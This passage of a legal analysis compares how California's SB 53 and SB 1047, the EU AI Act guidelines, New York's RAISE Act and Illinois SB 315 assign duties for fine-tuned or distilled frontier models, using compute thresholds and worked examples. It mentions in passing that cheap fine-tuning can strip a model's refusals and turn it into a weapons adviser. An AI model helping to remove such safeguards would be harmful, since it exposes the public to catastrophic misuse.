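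The two readings also differ when someone makes a small change to a model already above the threshold. Suppose the original took 1.5×10^26 operations to train, and a stranger spends $200 on another 2×10^20 to remove its refusals. The stranger is a frontier developer if all the computing that went into the model counts, but has no duties if only the stranger's own computing counts.

| Who did the training | Frontier developers, counting each person's own computing | Frontier developers, counting all the computing in the model |
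|---|---|---|
| One company does 9×10^25, then adds 3×10^25 | That company | That company |
| One company does 9×10^25, and another adds 3×10^25 | Nobody | The company that added 3×10^25 |
| One company does 1.5×10^26, and a stranger adds 2×10^20 | The original developer | The original developer and the stranger |
| One company does 1.5×10^26, and another adds 1.1×10^26 | Both companies | Both companies |

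There is some support for counting the original training run toward a fine-tuner's total. The definition of a frontier developer refers back to the specifications for a frontier model, which include that run, and the "preceding foundation model" does not have to be the developer's own. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written shortly before the legislature's final votes, stated that people who fine-tune someone else's model have no obligations. A commenter disputed this, quoting the counting rule and asking why a fine-tuner would not have to include the original run.

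Summaries of the law do little to settle the matter. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, includes any later modifications "applied to the model" but doesn't specify who applies them. JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a compliance guide, and the Future of Privacy Forum both describe the total as cumulative. That is accurate for a company that modifies its own model, but a bank that fine-tunes another company's model could easily conclude from these guides that it is a frontier developer.

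The better reading is probably that only a person's own computing counts. A frontier developer must have trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, and the computing the developer "has used, or intends to use" must pass the threshold. The stranger with $200 has not used 10^26 operations in any ordinary sense. The legislature also wrote in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

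Counting all the compute behind a modified model, including the original training, would have had strange results. If the Llama models had been above the threshold, the makers of their tens of thousands of modified versions would all have been frontier developers. Most would have faced no fines, because SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. But a bank with more than $500 million in revenue that spent $15,000 fine-tuning a frontier model for customer service would have become a large frontier developer. It would have had to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of the risks from its internal use of the model.

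Counting only a modifier's own computing is also easier, because a modifier knows how much computing it used but may not know how much went into the original model. The 25 percent rule in SB 1047's June draft had the same problem of depending on the original model's computing.

Its disadvantage is that several companies can build a very large model in turns without any of them becoming a frontier developer. One could train a model with 9.9×10^25 operations, and another could add the same amount, for a total of nearly 2×10^26. The law expressly combines the revenue of affiliated companies, but not their computing. A court might treat a parent and subsidiary that deliberately split a training run as one developer, but two unrelated companies would have a strong case against such treatment. SB 1047 probably had a similar gap when the original model was not covered.

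A modifier can also do much more computing before taking on duties than it could have under SB 1047. If only its own computing counts, it can add just under 10^26 operations to someone else's frontier model without becoming a frontier developer. At $1 per 10^18 operations, that would cost about $100 million. Under SB 1047, a modifier of a covered model would have become responsible after spending about $30 million.

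The law could deal with both difficult cases by counting all the computing in a model, but only for people who had added at least 10^25 operations themselves. The company that added 3×10^25 would then be a frontier developer, and the stranger with $200 would not. The law would still hold no modifier responsible for cheap, dangerous modifications, since no threshold based on computing can identify them.

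### Whether an outsider can trigger the original developer's duties

The main complaint about modified models in *More on SB 53* was that the draft required a report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model without specifying who had to have modified it. According to the post, this left unclear whether the original developer would have to update its report if an unaffiliated outsider substantially changed a published model. The developer could be fined even if it did not know about the change, or if the outsider was anonymous or refused to help. The post proposed adding one sentence clarifying that outsiders' modifications created no new reporting duties for the original developer.

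The legislature did not add the sentence, but the enacted wording mostly answers the objection. A frontier developer must publish the report "before, or concurrently with, deploying" the modified version, which most naturally means that whoever deploys the version owes the report. When an outsider fine-tunes a model and posts it, the outsider makes that version available, so the original developer has not deployed it. The deadline also supports this reading, because the original developer could not meet it for a version it did not know about.

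The rules for frameworks give the objection more support. A large frontier developer must explain how it determines when "its frontier models are substantially modified enough" to require a report, and this phrase does not specify who modifies them. But the phrase refers to reports required elsewhere in the law, so it is unlikely to create a duty that the reporting clause does not contain. The extra sentence would still have been useful, because it had no downside and would have saved developers from having to get a legal opinion.

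Hosted fine-tuning is a harder case because the developer makes the new version available to the customer. That looks like deployment by the developer, even though the customer decided what to change. If the change is substantial, the developer may have to publish a report on a model that only one customer can use. A large frontier developer can avoid most of this difficulty by setting a sensible standard for "substantially" in its framework, one that excludes minor changes such as fine-tuning on a few hundred polite emails.

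The post overlooked the duty to report incidents, which outsiders can more plausibly trigger. A critical safety incident includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and such a risk can arise from the developer's deployment of a model. Suppose terrorists download a frontier model, fine-tune it, and follow its expert instructions to make a chemical weapon that kills 60 people. The original developer's decision to publish the model may have materially contributed to those deaths. If so, the developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it.

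A developer could argue that the terrorists' copy was no longer one of "its frontier models", the only models the reporting duty covers. This argument would be weak if the weapon depended on knowledge from the original training. The committee's September analysis gives the example of a developer detecting that its model "helped develop a bioweapon", without limiting this to copies the developer runs.

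In this one respect, SB 53 goes further than SB 1047, which required reports only about the original model and derivatives the developer controlled. But the burden is modest, because the deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, and the law does not require developers to search other people's computers for incidents. *SB 53 FAQs* made the same point about the July draft, which used the same deadline. A developer of open-weight models would often learn of such an attack from the news, at about the same time as the state.

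### Frameworks, enforcement and the review due in January 2027

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish and follow frameworks, but each developer can decide how thoroughly to address fine-tuning by outsiders. In a few cases, developers have voluntarily gone further than the law requires. For example, OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before release by fine-tuning it as a hostile actor might.

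Even when a company runs such tests, the public may not see the most useful results. The law lets developers remove information from published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer would have good reason to remove a detailed account of how testers turned a model into a competent weapons adviser. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

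Developers also cannot make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models. A company might violate this rule if it advertised its safeguards as permanent after its own tests had shown that $200 of fine-tuning removed them. Good-faith statements are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances.

Only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's civil penalties, which are limited to $1 million per violation. SB 1047's penalties would have been larger but dependent on harm or an imminent threat. SB 53 allows a penalty before anyone is hurt, for example when a large frontier developer publishes weights without the required report. For a company with more than $500 million in revenue, the bad publicity might matter more than the fine.

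Employees may be the Attorney General's best source of information about releases that are legal but dangerous. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they reasonably believe that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. This protection also covers a frontier developer's smaller foundation models, which the transparency duties leave out. Such an employee could report that tests showed outsiders could easily make a model dangerous, and that managers planned to publish the weights anyway. But the Attorney General could not use SB 53 to stop the release merely because it was dangerous.

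From 1 January 2027, the law requires California's Office of Emergency Services to publish anonymised summaries of the incident reports it receives. The first summary may contain little about modified models. The reporting form must cover the date of an incident, a short description, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved a company's internal use of a model, but it does not have to cover whether someone had fine-tuned the model or who did so.

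The state's Department of Technology must also review the law's main definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It can only recommend changes to the legislature, whereas the July draft would have let the Attorney General change the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The department must consider technical developments, federal and international standards, and the views of groups including the open-source community. It must aim for definitions that let people find out early and easily whether the law covers them, and that let outsiders verify this.

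These aims give the department good reason to clarify the counting rule, which is part of the definition of a frontier model. It could recommend stating explicitly that a modifier counts only its own computing, or propose a minimum contribution. Its mandate covers the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not the meaning of a "substantially modified version" or the lack of duties for people who make small but dangerous changes. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risks and that these might require another law.

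## How other laws of 2025 and 2026 divide responsibility for modified models

SB 1047 would have set a threshold above which a modifier was responsible for its own fine-tuned model. SB 53 has no such threshold, but the European Union adopted one two months before Newsom signed SB 53. New York's legislature took a different approach in June 2025 with a rule for models trained on another model's outputs, but removed the rule nine months later.

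### The European one-third rule

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, roughly the company that develops the model and puts it on the European market under its own name. As Orrick explained in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the Act does not specify which modifications create a new model or who must then comply.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July, address this gap. Someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most advanced models). The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

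The Commission set the threshold as a fraction of the original model's training compute because training on the same data takes more computing when the model is larger. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, so training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and training it further on d tokens takes about 6Nd. A modifier therefore exceeds a third of the original compute only by using more than a third as much data as the original developer. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be more than 5 trillion tokens. Nous Research used about 390 million to make Hermes 3.

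The European rule resembles the 25 percent rule that California considered for two weeks in June 2024. It lets modifiers use more computing power before duties apply than SB 1047's fixed threshold of 3×10^25 operations would have. For an original model trained with 10^26 operations, the European threshold is 3.3×10^25, only slightly higher than SB 1047's. For an original trained with 10^27 operations, it is 3.3×10^26, eleven times SB 1047's.

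The Commission justifies the threshold by arguing that an original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the model's systemic risk. That argument is fair when another company trains the model on trillions of tokens of its own data. But it also suggests that the original provider should foresee some smaller changes, such as the removal of refusals.

The one-third figure is only an indicator, so in principle a modification that uses less compute could count. Somebody who fine-tunes a model into a competent weapons adviser has arguably changed its capabilities significantly, however little compute they used. Enforcement on this basis looks unlikely, because the European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they pass one third. The guidelines do not bind the courts, though the Commission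 bases its own enforcement on them.

### When the modifier does not know the original figure

A modifier may be unable to find out or estimate how much computing went into the original. The Commission then substitutes a third of one of its general thresholds:

- If the original is a model with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations, the modifier's threshold is about 3.3×10^24.
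- For any other general-purpose model, it is about 3.3×10^22, a third of the 10^23 operations at which the Commission normally starts treating a model as general-purpose.

At $1 per 10^18 operations, these amounts would cost about $3.3 million and $33,000. The second is within reach of a small company.

The substitutes can oddly give more duties to a modifier who knows less. If the original took 2×10^26 operations, a modifier who knows this can use up to 6.7×10^25 operations without becoming a provider, twenty times the limit for one who does not. The original developer can therefore decide which limit applies by publishing or withholding that figure. According to the *General FAQ*, providers must record how much computing they used in the documentation they keep for the authorities, but the FAQ does not list this among the information they must give companies that build on their models.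 California's 25 percent rule was a better solution because it came with a duty to supply the information.

The one-third threshold also leaves a gap when several companies modify a model in turn. If two companies each add 30 percent of the original computing, neither passes the threshold, although together they add 60 percent.

### What the modifier and the original provider owe

A modifier that becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has duties only for its own changes. It must document the modification, have a copyright policy for the data it added, and publish a summary of that data. It doesn't have to reconstruct the original developer's records, which it probably could not do.

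The duties are much heavier if the original model had systemic risk. The Commission then presumes that the modified model also has it, and the modifier must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The *General FAQ* is too reassuring when it describes the obligations for significant modifications as limited to documenting the changes, because a company cannot evaluate the risk of a modified model by looking only at what it added.

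The original provider keeps its duties whether or not the modifier acquires any. If its model has systemic risk, it must keep assessing and reducing that risk for as long as the model is in use. An open-source licence does not remove this duty, although it can exempt developers of less advanced models from some paperwork. Under the guidelines, nobody counts as the provider of a small fine-tuned version, but the risks from such versions count as foreseeable risks of the original model.

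The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, is more specific. Signatories commit to safeguards robust enough to withstand attacks such as hostile fine-tuning, taking into account how they release the model. On the experimental evidence so far, a developer that publishes weights cannot promise that the model's refusals will withstand such attacks. It would have to show that the model is not very dangerous without them, or keep the weights private. SB 1047 would have imposed a similar choice. The European threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of California's. Llama 3.1 405B is above it, though models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

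The original provider may be solely responsible for a model that a customer fine-tunes through its hosted service. The Commission decides case by case who has modified a model, and control of the weights may be an important factor. If the customer uploads examples and the host trains the model and keeps the result, the host could count as the modifier.

The original developer can pass on the whole responsibility for a model if it supplies the model outside the EU and clearly excludes its use in the EU. A company that builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU anyway becomes the model's provider, even if it didn't modify the model. SB 1047, by contrast, would have voided contract terms that shifted liability for the developer's violations.

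### Revisions and enforcement since July 2025

The European Commission kept the one-third rule and both substitute figures in the answers it published in April 2026, and added that its approach may change as the technology does. The EU also amended the AI Act that year. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, the amendments mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. The amended law, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*, still presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk.

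Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update that threshold, and that tens of models were expected to exceed it within months. If the Commission raised it, the substitute figure for modifiers of the most advanced models would rise in proportion, because that figure is defined as a third of the threshold.

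The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order it to recall a model, though a recall would not remove copies that others have already downloaded. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August.

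### New York's distillation clause

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a model counted as a "frontier model" if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations costing over $100 million, or if a developer made it by distilling a frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million. According to JD Supra, the Act's definition of distillation required the new model to be smaller than the original and similar in ability.

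SB 1047 did not cover distilled models because they are not copies of the original model. The European guidelines also largely leave out the link between a distilled model and its parent, since they don't count the compute used to train the parent. New York's clause on distilled models partly addressed Newsom's complaint that a law based on size would overlook small but dangerous models.

The clause would mostly have applied to big companies' own smaller models, because the Act's duties fell on "large developers", which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling another company's model would have made a frontier model without becoming a large developer.

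Ordinary fine-tuning of a frontier model was not distillation, because it does not produce a smaller model. The June bill instead addressed fine-tuning by placing duties on the original developer. A large developer had to test whether people could modify its model, or use it to create another frontier model, in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. The developer also could not deploy a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of such harm. These provisions were quite similar to those in SB 1047.

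Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with its sponsors on changes that the legislature then had to pass separately as "chapter amendments". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) shows that the signed version still contained the distillation clause. AI Law Wiki's *News New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* records that Hochul signed the amendments, which delayed enforcement to 1 January 2027, on 27 March 2026.

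The amendments to New York's RAISE Act removed the distillation clause and the $100 million training-cost threshold from the definition of a frontier model, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Large developers are now those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting their affiliates' revenue, as in SB 53. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that California's wording replaced much of the original text.

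A distilled model is now a frontier model only if it exceeds 10^26 operations, the same threshold that applies to any other model. Few will, since the point of distillation is to get similar ability from a smaller model. A company that spends $20 million on a distilled model would have exceeded the old $5 million threshold, but at $1 per 10^18 operations it would use about 2×10^25 operations, a fifth of the new threshold.

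### Audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028 and could matter for modified models if they check whether companies keep their safety promises. Auditors would then be more likely to catch a developer that promised to test its model by fine-tuning it as an attacker would, but didn't. The audits don't directly address changes made by outsiders, such as someone who spends $200 to remove a model's refusals.

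### One fine-tune under each law

Suppose a company downloads a model trained with 2×10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with another 4×10^25, a fifth of the original amount. At $1 per 10^18 operations, the original training cost $200 million and the fine-tuning $40 million. The company has trained no other large models.

| Law | Does the modifier become responsible for the new model? | What the original developer owes |
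|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | Yes, as the developer of a new covered model | Reasonable care over its own model, including the risk that others use it to make another covered model |
| SB 53 | No if only its own computing counts, yes if the original's counts too | A transparency report, plus a safety framework if it is a large developer |
| EU guidelines, original's computing known | No, because 20 percent is less than a third | Continuing assessment and reduction of systemic risk |
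| EU guidelines, original's computing unknown | Yes, because 4×10^25 is twelve times the substitute threshold | The same |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | No, because it has spent less than $100 million | Tests that consider modification, and no deployment at unreasonable risk |
| RAISE Act, amended in 2026 | As under SB 53, if New York counts computing the same way | Largely as under SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As under SB 53, if Illinois counts computing the same way | Yearly audits from 2028, if it is a large developer |

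SB 1047 is the only one of these that clearly makes the modifier responsible. Under the European rules, the answer depends on what the modifier knows, but the modifier's figures need not be very precise. The Commission accepts estimates within 30 percent, and if the original model had actually taken only 1.4×10^26 operations, the fine-tune would still be about 29 percent of that.

On the better reading of SB 53, a company that spent $40 million changing a frontier model would probably have no duties in California.

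### Federal pressure on the state laws

Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI in December 2025, shortly before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for federal legislation to override many of them. The order could not override state laws on its own. That would take an act of Congress or successful court challenges.

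The state laws remained valid at the start of December 2026. SB 53 had been in force since January, and New York had opened registration for large developers before its law was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Illinois law was due to take effect the same day.

If Congress overrode these statutes, the direct effect on modified models would be small, because SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act contain few duties about them. A federal law that also barred negligence claims would matter much more to original developers, since those claims are the main way someone injured by a modified copy could seek compensation from them. In either case, the European duties would still apply to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.
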